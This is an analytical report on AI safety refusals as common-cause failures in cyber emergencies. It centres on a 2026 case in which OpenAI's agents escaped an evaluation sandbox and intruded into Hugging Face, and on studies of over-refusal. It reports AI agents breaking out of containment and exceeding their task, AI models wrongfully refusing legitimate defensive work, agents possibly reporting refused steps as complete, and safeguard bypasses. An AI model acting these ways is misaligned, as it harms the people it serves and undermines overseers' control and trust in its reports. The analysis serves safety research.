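# Safety controls that fail during emergencies: AI refusals as common-cause failures

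## What refusal layers and common-cause failures are

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to large AI models over the internet, and they build these services to decline some requests so that the models don't help people break into computer systems or make biological weapons. But a good deal of legitimate work resembles the harmful kind. A hospital's security team that finds malicious software on its servers needs to take that software apart to learn what it does, and its request for help would contain much of what an attacker's would. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) points out that defenders and attackers use the same words.

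Requests of this sort become more common in an emergency, and refusals may too. In July 2026, AI models refused when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, asked them to help analyse an attack. Nuclear engineers have long studied a pattern that looks similar, called common-cause failure, in which one event disables several safeguards at once.

### The parts of a refusal layer

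A refusal layer is everything that can make an AI service decline a request: the model's training, separate classifiers that screen traffic, and rules that apply to a whole account.

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers write a detailed refusal policy, produce example requests and responses from it, and train the model on them. The tendency to refuse is then part of the model and has no separate off switch. The user sees a refusal as text, perhaps an apology or a suggestion to consult a professional. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a page for software developers, lists these refusals as standard text responses, so a program calling the model gets no code to tell a refusal from an answer.

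A classifier is a smaller, separate AI system that monitors the exchange and stops the main model when a request or response looks dangerous. The effect of a block depends on how the user reached the model. In Anthropic's own apps, a blocked request to Claude Fable 5.2 usually goes to an older, weaker model from the company's Opus line, and the user is told about the switch, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. If the user has turned switching off, the conversation pauses instead. A fallback is any tool, model or procedure that takes over when the first choice refuses or is unavailable, and Anthropic tells users to expect "high fallback rates" for offensive security techniques such as building exploits.

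Programs that call the model directly instead receive a response that is empty or breaks off partway, with a label marking it as a refusal and often a category such as "cyber". The call still counts as successful, so a company that watches only its error rates will not notice. These programs switch to a weaker model only if the customer has set that up. Even then, the switch can fail during an emergency, when traffic rises. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns that fallbacks "degrade to refusals under load" if the customer's traffic allowance on the second model is too small. The classifiers also read everything the model reads, including uploaded files and search results, so when an incident responder (someone who investigates and contains a cyberattack during or just after it) uploads an attacker's script, the classifiers read the attacker's words along with the responder's.

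Account rules depend on a customer's recent requests as well as the current one. On some of its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI may respond to a high volume of risky-looking security or biology requests by running extra checks on every request from that account, on any subject. The user waits longer and then gets either the answer or the line "This content can't be shown". The user may also be offered a retry on a faster, less capable model. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a stricter rule for programs that call its most cyber-capable models. Past certain thresholds, the company may temporarily revoke access, and if a customer has not given each of its users a separate identifier, the whole organisation may lose access. The page mentions a seven-day period and a way to appeal, and says the system may occasionally flag legitimate defensive work. A security team defending against an attack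 sends this kind of burst of requests, and seven days would be a long time for it to wait.

### Wrongful refusals and missed misuse

A refusal layer can make two kinds of error. It can refuse a legitimate request, which is a wrongful refusal (a false positive), or let a harmful request through, which is missed misuse (a false negative).

Missed misuse and wrongful refusals are linked because of how a classifier works. It scores each request by how dangerous it looks, and the service blocks requests that score above a threshold the provider picks. If every harmful request scored higher than every legitimate one, some threshold would separate them perfectly. In security work the scores overlap, so moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error tends to increase the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service receives 1,000 legitimate security requests and 10 harmful ones. A high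 threshold might block 6 of the harmful requests and 20 of the legitimate ones, while a lower threshold might block 9 of the harmful ones and 200 of the legitimate ones. Lowering the threshold would then reduce missed misuse from four cases to one but add 180 wrongful refusals.

Anthropic has described making this trade on purpose. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably benign, which it calls a safety margin, and that it made this margin much wider for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model. After Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more requests during routine coding and debugging. Trained refusal involves the same trade-off, though it has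 no visible threshold. Anthropic found that in Claude Code, its programming tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious security requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refuses more legitimate ones.

A better classifier can ease the trade-off because it separates the two sets of scores more clearly. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind the biology classifier and retrained it, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology fallbacks. Some of that reduction came from deciding to allow more. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no before-and-after figure for missed misuse, so it is hard to say how much of the reduction came without missing more misuse.

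Refusal layers can also be too strict and too lax at once. Linder and colleagues gave three leading models two requests for identical actions that differed only in their preamble. All three models refused one request and carried out the other. Changing the refusal threshold can't fix this, because the score depends on the preamble rather than the action.

Providers' counts of false positives can leave out some wrongful refusals. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 has a wider safety margin but fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. It defines false positives there as uses the classifier "is not intended to block", so a benign request inside the safety margin doesn't count, because the company meant to block it. This report still calls that a wrongful refusal, because it is one to the person who needed the answer.

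### Average and crisis refusal rates

Providers usually publish refusal rates as averages over all traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer set of Anthropic's classifiers, trained to catch questions about weapons of mass destruction, refused 0.05% of live traffic, compared with 0.38% for the earlier system. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it put the refusal rate for that model's safeguards at under 5% of sessions.

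Such figures say little about emergencies. Suppose that 1% of legitimate requests come from people in a crisis and the service refuses 60% of those, while it refuses 1% of all other legitimate requests. The average is

0.01 × 60% + 0.99 × 1% = 0.60% + 0.99% = 1.59%,

or about 1.6%. Anyone watching the average would see a service that accepts more than 98 legitimate requests in 100. The crisis refusal rate, meaning the share of legitimate requests refused during an emergency, is 60%. The rarer the crisis requests are, the better they hide: at one request in 1,000 the same 60% lifts the average only from 1% to 1.06%.

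Something similar happened when outside organisations tested Fable 5. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, published in June 2026 by the AI newsletter *The Batch*, collected their results. The testing company Vals AI reported that the model refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity. When Vals counted every refusal as a wrong answer, the model's overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. Other testers saw the model decline or hand over about 8% of tasks on one collection and 35% on another. The safeguards were much the same throughout, but the mix of tasks varied. None of these tests took place in an emergency, so they don't measure the refusal rate in a crisis, but they show that an overall average can hide frequent refusals in particular subjects.

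Tuning can create the blind spot. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of several of their classifiers so that each would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. This fixes the refusal rate for ordinary users but not for people in a crisis. Crisis requests may also look suspicious because they are rare. Linder and colleagues propose that providers weigh a request's offensive risk against its defensive benefit, and one of their five measures is how often legitimate users would send such a request in normal practice. They treat a low frequency as a possible sign of malice, but legitimate work that defenders do only during an attack will also score low.

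### Common-cause failure

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines common-cause failures as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". For practical purposes, the failures must also occur within a period when both components are needed.

A traveller who must not miss an early flight sets two alarm clocks. Having more than one component able to do the same job is called redundancy. If each clock fails one morning in 100, and the failures are independent, both will fail on only one morning in 10,000. But if both clocks run off the same wall socket, and half of each clock's failures come from power cuts, which happen one night in 200, both will fail at least one morning in 200. That is fifty times as often as if the failures were independent. The power cut is the root cause, and the shared socket is the coupling factor, the common property through which one cause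 reaches several components. A shared design, supplier, location or procedure can also be a coupling factor. Engineers measure the effect with the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that also disable its redundant partners.

A third clock in the same socket would not help much, but a wind-up clock would, because it keeps running during a power cut. The European Nuclear Society's glossary entry *Diversity* uses that term for building multiple safety devices that work on physically or technically different principles. An incident responder with accounts at two AI companies has redundancy, but whether they have diversity depends on whether the two services refuse the same things.

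Designers must also decide what a control does when it breaks or is unsure. When the power goes out, the electric lock on a bank vault should stay shut, or "fail closed", while the lock on a fire exit should release, or "fail open". OpenAI advises developers whose AI agents can take sensitive security actions to make them fail closed when no review is available. Anthropic's safety margin fails closed in the wider sense that it blocks doubtful cases. Switching to a weaker model falls between the two, because the user gets an answer, but it may not be good enough for the job.

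### Patterns that look alike from the inside

A responder who gets repeated refusals during an attack will naturally blame the attack. The attack could be causing the refusals in several ways, which need different remedies.

The emergency may itself cause the refusals. A burst of security requests can trip an account rule, and the service then delays or blocks requests it would have answered the day before.

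The emergency may instead only raise demand for work that the service refuses every day. Suppose a security team sends 500 requests a week to a service that refuses 60% of requests to analyse malicious software and 1% of everything else. In a quiet week, 5 of the requests concern malicious software, and the team gets about 8 refusals. During an attack, 400 concern malicious software, and it gets about 241. The team's refusal rate rises from 1.6% to 48%, although the service has not changed. This problem is easier to find in advance, because the team can send the same requests on a quiet afternoon and count the refusals. That test would miss an account rule that only a week of heavy use triggers.

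In another kind of failure, one outside event disables both a control and the system it protects. For example, a network fault takes down a company's servers and the badge readers on the server-room door, so the engineers who could repair the servers cannot get in. This is the clearest kind of common-cause failure, but nobody has judged a request dangerous, so better classifiers would not help. The engineers could get in with a metal key.

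### Whether a refusal is a failure

Nuclear engineers can usually agree on what counts as a failed component, such as a pump that does not pump. Failure is harder to define for a classifier that blocks a request to analyze live malware, because the classifier may be working as its makers intended. If they deliberately built in a safety margin, they may have expected such a request to be legitimate and chosen to block it anyway.

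Whether a refusal counts as a failure depends partly on whose system is being analyzed. In the responder's plan for handling an attack, the AI service is a component that should return an analysis, so a refusal can be a failure almost regardless of the reason for it. In the provider's plan, the component is the refusal layer, which is meant to keep dangerous people from getting dangerous help, so the same refusal can be a success.

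Another difference limits how far the engineering carries over. Making a refusal layer more permissive helps attackers, who can claim to be in an emergency as readily as defenders can, whereas a pump has no opponent who gains when engineers make it easier to start. A refusal layer is also doing its designed job when it refuses, so when does it help to treat a refusal as a component failure?

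## Hugging Face, July 2026: AI models that refused to analyse an attack

Treating a refusal as a component failure makes most sense when someone was relying on the answer, as Hugging Face's security team was in July 2026. The team had more than 17,000 recorded events from an intruder, too many to read quickly by hand, so it wanted AI models to analyse them. The first models it tried, Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Fable, refused a large part of the work.

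### The attack and the alert

The intruder turned out to be a group of OpenAI's models. OpenAI was using 898 exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well they could break into software. It ran the models without the classifiers it applies to customers' traffic, so that it could see their full ability. They worked as agents, which choose and carry out their own steps. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some got stuck on exercises that no model had ever solved, found a way out of their isolated test environment, and looked for answers on other companies' servers. No human directed the break-in. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and a smaller part came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company sells.

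Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters, according to Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, a summary for the security-testing company SecureLayer7. The actions ran from 02:28 UTC on Thursday 9 July to 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July. The agents spent the first two days preparing outside Hugging Face. They entered its production systems on Saturday 11 July, and 7,677 of the actions date from that day, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. By Sunday they had administrator-level control of several groups of servers. They took passwords and access keys and copied some internal data, including solutions to the exercises. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public.

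Hugging Face was already using a language model to separate real signals from daily noise in its security alerts, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits that triage with raising the alarm. But the alarm did not reach anyone straight away. Hatagale writes that the system combined the signals into a coherent picture of an attack but did not mark the alert as critical or page the engineer on call, which delayed the response. But noze, working from the same timeline, says that the signals were never combined while the attack was running. Hugging Face's own first account fits Hatagale's version better, because it says that the correlation of signals flagged the compromise. The worst of the attack had fallen on a weekend, and the repairs listed in that account include a change that makes a severe signal page a responder "in minutes, any day of the week".

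The team first tried to analyse the log with hosted models, which run on a provider's machines and which customers use over the internet. The providers' guardrails blocked the requests. The team then set up GLM-5.2 on its own machines. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which publishes the parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run it. The team used it to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. The team also used GLM-5.2 to decode data that the agents had disguised. According to noze, a simple scan had found only a quarter of the secrets in the logs.

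Hugging Face published its first account on 16 July, without knowing who had attacked it and without naming the models that refused. The next day OpenAI, which had not yet connected the attack with its own tests, asked as a Hugging Face customer whether its data was affected. According to the technical report OpenAI released on 26 August, its staff found Hugging Face credentials on 20 July while investigating strange activity on their own network. They contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials replaced, and learned that it had already replaced two of them in response to the attack. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on 27 July that identified the models that had refused, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

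### Why an attack log looks like an attack

The evidence of a break-in consists largely of the commands the intruder ran, the code the intruder delivered to the victim's machines and the messages that controlled that code. Hugging Face had to submit large volumes of all three, so even a polite and accurate question would reach the classifiers alongside thousands of lines of text from a real attack.

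Removing the dangerous lines first would not help, because the responder needs those lines explained. Explaining the request to the model helps only a little, because an intruder whose attack had partly worked could send the same log, claim to be the victim, and ask which steps had failed and why. Hugging Face said that the guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", and it's hard to see how they could from the content of the request alone.

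Hatagale adds that the guardrails treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one. The two are different acts, but a clear account of how an exploit works, which a defender needs to fix the vulnerability, is also most of what another attacker would need to use the exploit.

Experts had trouble with the same material. Fragments of the test exercises were scattered across Hugging Face's servers, and the responders could not tell that code from real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. According to Rob T. Lee, writing for the security training organisation SANS, they rebuilt roughly a third of the company's infrastructure from clean copies rather than sort the two. A classifier that sees only the text is unlikely to separate harmless code from hostile code better than the people who owned the servers.

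The most precise published figure is that the models refused "a large part" of the work, which implies that they did some of it. A partial refusal can still spoil an analysis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the team had split the 17,600 actions into 176 batches of 100 and that a model had refused 30% of the batches. About 53 batches would have gone unread. If the refusals were random, the team would have missed about 30% of the actions of each kind. But a classifier blocks whatever looks most dangerous, so the refused batches could easily have included all 56 of the recovered actions, about 0.3%, that involved carrying data out of Hugging Face's systems.

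### What failed together

Opus and Fable would presumably have refused to analyse the same log on any other day, so it is not quite right to say that the attack disabled the defenders' AI tools. The attack only increased the team's need for that kind of analysis.

Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, raised another danger when he told *Fortune* that in an active incident a team can't have its tools refusing or "getting your account flagged" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). A flagged account would mean that the emergency itself had caused refusals. But in its disclosure, Hugging Face attributes the refusals to the content it sent and mentions no flagged account.

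If the content triggered the refusals, a trial run with an old attack log would have exposed the problem weeks earlier. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends that anyone whose emergency plan relies on a commercial model run this test with real malicious material, because a model that would refuse a real log might accept a tidy made-up example.

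The refusals by Opus and Fable still count as a common-cause failure, since one cause made both models fail while the team needed them. The root cause was a refusal policy that covers the analysis of live attack material, and the attack triggered it. The coupling factor was their shared supplier, Anthropic, which trains both models and decides what their safeguards should block. A team with access to Opus and Fable has redundancy with little diversity, like the traveller with two alarm clocks on one socket. Anthropic's ready-made fallback from Fable to an Opus model has the same weakness.

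Models from more than one company may have refused, but nobody has published enough information to be sure. Hugging Face's first disclosure refers to "providers" in the plural, while the later timeline names only Anthropic's models. If another company's models also refused, the coupling factor was something the industry shares, such as a common idea of what a dangerous request looks like.

GLM-5.2 did not fail with the others. Running a model on one's own machines removes the provider's classifiers and account rules, so only the model's training can still make it refuse. GLM-5.2's training did not stop it from analysing the attack. Its supplier, policy and operator all differed from those of the Claude models.

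The team's own model did have the same owner as the systems under attack, though. The agents had gained administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers. If they had set out to destroy things, they might have taken down the machines that the team needed for its model. But they were unusually careful, and every destructive command they sent to the company's cloud provider was in a test mode that simulates the action without performing it. A criminal gang that encrypts servers for ransom would not be so careful, and a self-hosted model on the same network could be lost along with everything else.

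The missed page happened in the same emergency but had a separate cause, because the alerting system rated the attack's severity too low. The two problems needed different fixes, since a more permissive Claude would not have woken the engineer on call and a higher severity rating would not have got the log analysed. Engineers who count every failure in an emergency as one common-cause failure will wrongly look for a single remedy.

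The triage model kept working throughout, even though it was also a language model reading signs of an attack. Hugging Face has not said which model it uses for triage or where it runs. Whichever model it is, its task is milder than analysing the attack, because it can judge whether activity looks suspicious without explaining how an exploit works.

### What the refusals cost

The refusals, the switch to GLM-5.2 and the first full analysis all happened within about four days. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", and by then it had already run GLM-5.2 over the full log. Nobody outside the company knows how long the switch itself took.

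Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, goes further in *The safety penalty*, claiming that moving to GLM-5.2 delayed the response, but it gives no figure or source. Hugging Face stresses how fast the analysis went. They can both be right, because Hugging Face is comparing the analysis with doing it by hand, and Talos with using a model that was willing from the start. If the analysis would have taken 72 hours by hand and 6 hours with a willing model, and finding and setting up that model took a day, the team would have finished in 30 hours. Hugging Face's "hours instead of days" describes the time saved by using AI at all, not the time lost to the refusals.

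The refusals may have held up the analysis without slowing the effort to stop the attack. The software developer Vincent Schmalbach points out that Hugging Face never said the blocks delayed containment. The agents had performed 16,483 recovered actions by the end of Sunday 12 July, so a log of more than 17,000 actions must run into Monday, when Hugging Face cut the agents off. The company therefore probably finished the analysis it describes after the attack was over. If so, the refusals mostly delayed finding out what had happened.

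That work is still urgent. Until the responders know which passwords and keys an intruder has copied, they can't be sure they have cancelled them all, and the intruder can use any that remain to get back in. Even so, the missed page looks like the more harmful failure, because it gave the agents extra time inside.

Hugging Face might have avoided the refusals by joining a verified-access programme. Anthropic and OpenAI both run such programmes, which relax some refusals for users whose identity and work the company has checked. By April 2026, three months before the attack, Anthropic's programme already existed, as Helton (2026) noted in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*. It is not known whether Hugging Face had applied to it. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme only after the incident, and membership there would not have changed what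 Anthropic's models refused.

On 27 July the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, released *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026). Gadi Evron, chief executive of the security company Knostic, led the work, with contributors from SANS and other organisations. The association says the report drew on input from more than 50 security chiefs and other leaders, and Lee, who co-wrote it, reports that the team at Hugging Face reviewed it. *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* recommends testing an open-weight model with strong security skills before needing one. "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is," Lee writes. A provider may well grant an exception to a company under attack, but someone has to read the request, believe it and act on it while the attack goes on.

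Other advice was more moderate. Mari DeGrazia teaches a SANS course on using local models in investigations, so she has some interest in their success, but in *When Frontier Models Say No* she tells investigators to keep both local and frontier models and use whichever suits the job. Apart from refusals, she also gives a security reason for using local models, which is that attack logs are full of stolen passwords and sending them to an outside company spreads them further.

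### Whether only defenders pay for guardrails

Hugging Face called its experience "the asymmetry problem" because its attacker was bound by no usage policy, while guardrails blocked its own investigators. Cisco Talos calls the friction a "safety penalty" that the adversary doesn't face. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. Delangue told Forlini that attackers "obviously don't respect any guardrails" and that defenders need the same capabilities. His business depends on open models, and he had opposed restrictions on them before.

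The attack is weaker support for this view than it first seemed. On 16 July Hugging Face guessed that the attacker had either tricked a hosted model into misbehaving or used an open-weight model without restrictions. Both guesses were wrong, because OpenAI, which built the models, had deliberately reduced their refusals and left off its classifiers. No ordinary customer can do that. OpenAI maintains in its technical report that its production guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but the incident can't show that criminals get past guardrails, because these agents weren't subject to the ones a criminal would face.

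A better test appeared two weeks later. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, obtained the files of a Chinese-speaking attacker whose own AI agent had accidentally put them on the open internet. The attacker had gone after more than 460 targets and had set up several AI models for the work, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's. OpenAI confirmed to Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests and that it had disabled an account it believed was the attacker's after the user's repeated attempts. For the automated attacks, the attacker settled on DeepSeek, a Chinese model that Unit 42 describes as having minimal safety controls.

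So the guardrails did hinder this attacker, though it is harder to say how much. All the automated attacks that Unit 42 could reconstruct failed, while the attacker manually stole data from three organisations and took control of software on 11 systems. Unit 42 attributes the failures to the targets, which happened to require a login or lacked a setting that the exploit needed, and judges that the attacks would have succeeded against less protected targets. The failures are therefore weak evidence that the refusals had forced the attacker onto a worse model.

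The evidence about the American models is also weaker than some coverage suggested. Hyrax's *DeepSeek Ran 460 Attacks Autonomously. Claude Said No* (2026) reports in its headline a refusal by Anthropic's model that Unit 42 did not find. The recovered history of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, contains ten entries: connection tests, checks of which model was running, and a request to install software. No conversations survive from Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. Unit 42 found that the attacker had given Codex full access to folders of attack code, and it calls the overlap between those folders and the successful attacks "notable". OpenAI's safeguards may have blocked some requests and let others through.

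Cisco Talos gives another example that counts against its own claim. It says that state-sponsored hackers moved their research to models they ran themselves after American providers banned them. Hugging Face made much the same move for much the same reason, so any penalty from switching applied to the hackers as well as the defenders.

The size of the penalty depends on how much worse the replacement model is. Talos believes that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. If that's true for a given task, Sacks has a point that refusing it does little to stop an attacker who can download a substitute. But a defender who downloaded the same substitute in advance also loses little from the refusal. Where the gap is wide, a refusal hurts the defender more but also keeps something valuable from the attacker. GLM-5.2 handled the log analysis well, which suggests a narrow gap for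 that task but is weak evidence about harder offensive work. Nobody outside OpenAI could download or buy the model that led the break-in at Hugging Face.

The remaining asymmetry is in timing. Hatagale observes that an attacker has unlimited time to prepare, while a defender already under attack has none. The attacker in Unit 42's report could try one model, lose an account and move to the next without time pressure. Hugging Face's team did not learn which models would refuse until it needed them to analyse the attack. It was still better placed than most, because hosting open models is its business. A hospital or a small company might have needed days to get GLM-5.2 running, if it had the hardware at all.

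This narrower version of the argument doesn't require providers to drop their guardrails. Hugging Face wrote in its disclosure, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models," and it reported its experience to the providers concerned. It recommended that other defenders vet a capable model and have it ready to run on their own machines before an incident. Defenders who do that encounter the refusals before an emergency, when refusals cause them about as little trouble as they cause the attacker.

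## Refusal rates measured during a student cyber defence competition

Hugging Face gave no refusal rate, but Campbell and colleagues at the AI data company Scale AI measured one using requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. In March 2026 they reported how three models answered 2,390 of these requests. The competition permits this work, so they treat every request as legitimate and every refusal as wrongful.

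### How the authors counted refusals

Each of the 2,390 conversations consists of one request and one answer. The answers came from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, all released in 2024. The authors don't report how they divided the requests among the models, so the models may have faced different questions.

A program marked an answer as a refusal if the answer contained any of a set of phrases, such as "I'm unable to", "against our guidelines", "potentially malicious" or "could be used for". The last two are a problem because they are also common in helpful security advice. An answer that told a student which open port "could be used for" an attack, and how to close it, would count as a refusal.

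To check the program, three of the authors read 200 of the answers. The program agreed with their majority verdict 80% of the time, but it marked 50% of the answers as refusals and they marked only 35%. By their verdict, 35 of the 100 answers the program marked were not refusals, and 5 of the 100 it left unmarked were. They conclude that their published rates are upper bounds, which doesn't quite follow. They describe the 200 answers as a random sample, but a random sample should have contained about 24 answers the program had marked, not 100, so they probably added extra ones on purpose. If so, the same error rates across the whole collection would produce about 100 false alarms and about 105 missed refusals, which would nearly cancel and leave the overall rate almost unchanged. Comparisons between kinds of request are less reliable, because the false alarms probably cluster in answers that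 discuss attacks.

The authors also used keywords to label each request by task, by whether it contained any of 11 attack words such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell", and by whether it claimed authorisation. They then compared refusal rates with chi-square tests, which estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed.

### What the models refused

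The program marked 291 answers (12.2%) as refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of its requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The rates varied more by task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing weak points in a system's configuration), 34.3% about malware analysis, 22.7% about vulnerability assessment and 18.9% about incident response, but none about log analysis.

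Hardening had the highest refusal rate, which is odd because locking down a server sounds much less like an attack than taking a virus apart. The faulty phrases may be part of the reason, since advice on hardening largely consists of naming things an attacker could use. The sample may also be small. The paper gives no counts for the task rates, and 43.8% could mean 7 refusals in 16 requests or 70 in 160.

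Requests containing an attack word were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the rest. This 2.72-fold difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The authors call the two groups semantically equivalent, but they did not match the requests in pairs, so those with attack words may also have been riskier.

The published percentages imply that only about 118 of the 2,390 requests contained any of the 11 attack words, and that the models refused about 36 of those. The other 255 refusals, nearly nine in ten of the total, were of requests that contained none of these words.

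These rates can also be used to estimate roughly how much an emergency could increase refusals just by changing what people ask. If the share of requests with attack words rose from 5% to 50%, and the two refusal rates stayed the same, the overall refusal rate would rise from about 12% to about 21%.

### Words or meaning

The authors next tested how well different facts about a request predicted a refusal. One predictor used embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They scored each predictor on requests it had not seen, using AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen refused request above a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1.

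Embeddings alone scored 0.827. Attack words and claims of authorisation together scored 0.572 and the task category scored 0.569, both little better than guessing. Refused requests were also close to each other in meaning. On average, 32.7% of the ten requests nearest to a refused one were refused, compared with 12.3% of the ten nearest to an answered one.

Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models react to how close a request's meaning is to harmful material, not just to forbidden words. Their example is "how does this persistence mechanism work?", where persistence means the ability of malicious software to survive a restart. The question contains none of the 11 words, but it is close in meaning to a request for help building such a mechanism.

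The conclusion is plausible, but the gap between 0.827 and 0.572 makes the evidence for it look stronger than it is. A word that appears in only 5% of requests can't help to rank the other 95%, however strongly it affects refusals. On the published figures, a predictor based only on whether a request contained an attack word would score about 0.54, even though requests with those words were refused nearly three times as often. Embeddings also carry information about the words themselves. If many students asked almost the same question, the predictor could have scored well by matching near-copies.

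Even so, the clustering matters to a team under attack because its requests will tend to be similar in meaning. Once a model has refused one, the team should expect more refusals on the same subject, and replacing a suspicious word may not help.

### Claims of authorisation

The models refused requests more often when students said they were authorised to do the work. They refused 21.8% of requests with such a claim and 11.6% of those without. Among requests containing an attack word, they refused 50% of those with a claim and 28.7% of those without.

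The percentages imply that the 50% figure comes from only about ten requests that contained both, five of which the models refused, so the difference from 28.7% could easily be due to chance. The labels are also imprecise. The phrases that count as a claim of authority include "blue team" and "authorized", but also "competition" and "defender", so a question about Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program, would apparently count.

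People may also be more likely to mention their authority when they know that a request looks bad. To separate the effect of the claim from that of the task, the researchers had a language model rewrite requests without the claim, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is the study's best evidence that the claim itself increases refusals, but the drop amounts to only about ten refusals. The study also describes rewriting the refused requests but doesn't mention rewriting the answered ones. If the answered ones were left alone, the rate could not rise, and it could fall even if removing the claim had no effect, because a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time with the same wording.

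In the one published example, Llama refused to help write a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. The user had said it was for a "competition try-out" to train "our cyber athletes". Llama agreed after the request was reworded to describe the event as a challenge and the purpose as improving skills. This user wanted an attack tool for a training event, so not every request came from someone fighting off an attack.

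The authors offer two explanations. A claim of authority may confirm to the model that the request is sensitive, or the model may have learned that people who try to trick it often begin with such a claim. Attackers do make these claims. Smith (2025), in *Anthropic says it ‘disrupted’ what it calls ‘the first documented case’*, reported that the group behind an espionage campaign had posed as a security firm doing defensive testing.

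A model that can't check a claim can reasonably ignore it. Whether it should count the claim against the user depends on whether attackers make such claims more often than defenders do. About 5% of the competition requests contained one. If 20% of attackers' requests did, a claim would quadruple the odds that the sender was an attacker, and a more cautious response would make sense even though it hurt honest users. If attackers made the claim no more often than defenders, the extra refusals would be a mistake. The study included no requests from attackers, so it can't show which is the case.

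Linder and colleagues consider stated purpose unreliable, and they had experts rate requests on technical content alone. Anthropic seems to be moving in a similar direction. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 notes that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, and treats this as a weakness. Defenders should therefore not count on future models accepting such claims. A provider that wants to consider a user's authority can check it outside the conversation, as verified-access programmes do.

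### The missing calm period

All the requests come from the competition, which simulates an emergency, so there is no calm period to compare them with. The 12.2% refusal rate therefore can't show whether refusals rise when an emergency begins.

*AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) labels each request by whether it concerned an active incident, prevention or the aftermath, which would have allowed a partial comparison, but it gives no rates for these groups and describes the result only in words. The models seemed somewhat more likely to help when a student described damage already under way, but this difference disappeared if the request also contained attack words or a claim of authorisation. If this holds up, mentioning an emergency makes refusal slightly less likely, and any rise in refusals during a crisis comes from the material that defenders have to ask about,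 which fits what happened at Hugging Face.

The study also does not measure how much harm the refusals did. The authors say they compared each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but they report no result. A student who can rephrase a question or look up the answer in a minute loses little. The authors worry more about AI agents that do defensive work unsupervised, because an agent may fail at a refused step and still report the job as complete.

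### Why log analysis had no refusals

The labels explain much of the apparent contradiction between the zero refusals for log analysis and the events of July 2026, when Claude models refused much of the same task at Hugging Face. The program that assigned the labels checked eight task categories in a fixed order, with log analysis last, and gave each request the first one that matched. "Find the exploit in this log" would count as vulnerability assessment, and "check this log for signs of compromise" as incident response. A mention of malware, passwords or a firewall would also have moved a request to another category. Only the mildest requests were left in the log analysis category, such as how to search a log for a date. Hugging Face's request would probably have counted as malware analysis or incident response, where the models did refuse.

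The material differed as well, since a student can ask how to search a log without pasting in any of the attacker's code.

A newer test supports this explanation. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave AI agents 31 questions about the logs of a fictional company that had suffered a defaced website and a ransomware infection. They ran each question three times, for 93 runs per model. Claude Fable 5 refused at some point in 5 of its runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 2, while the GPT-5.6 models never refused. Fable 5 still earned 88.4% of the available points.

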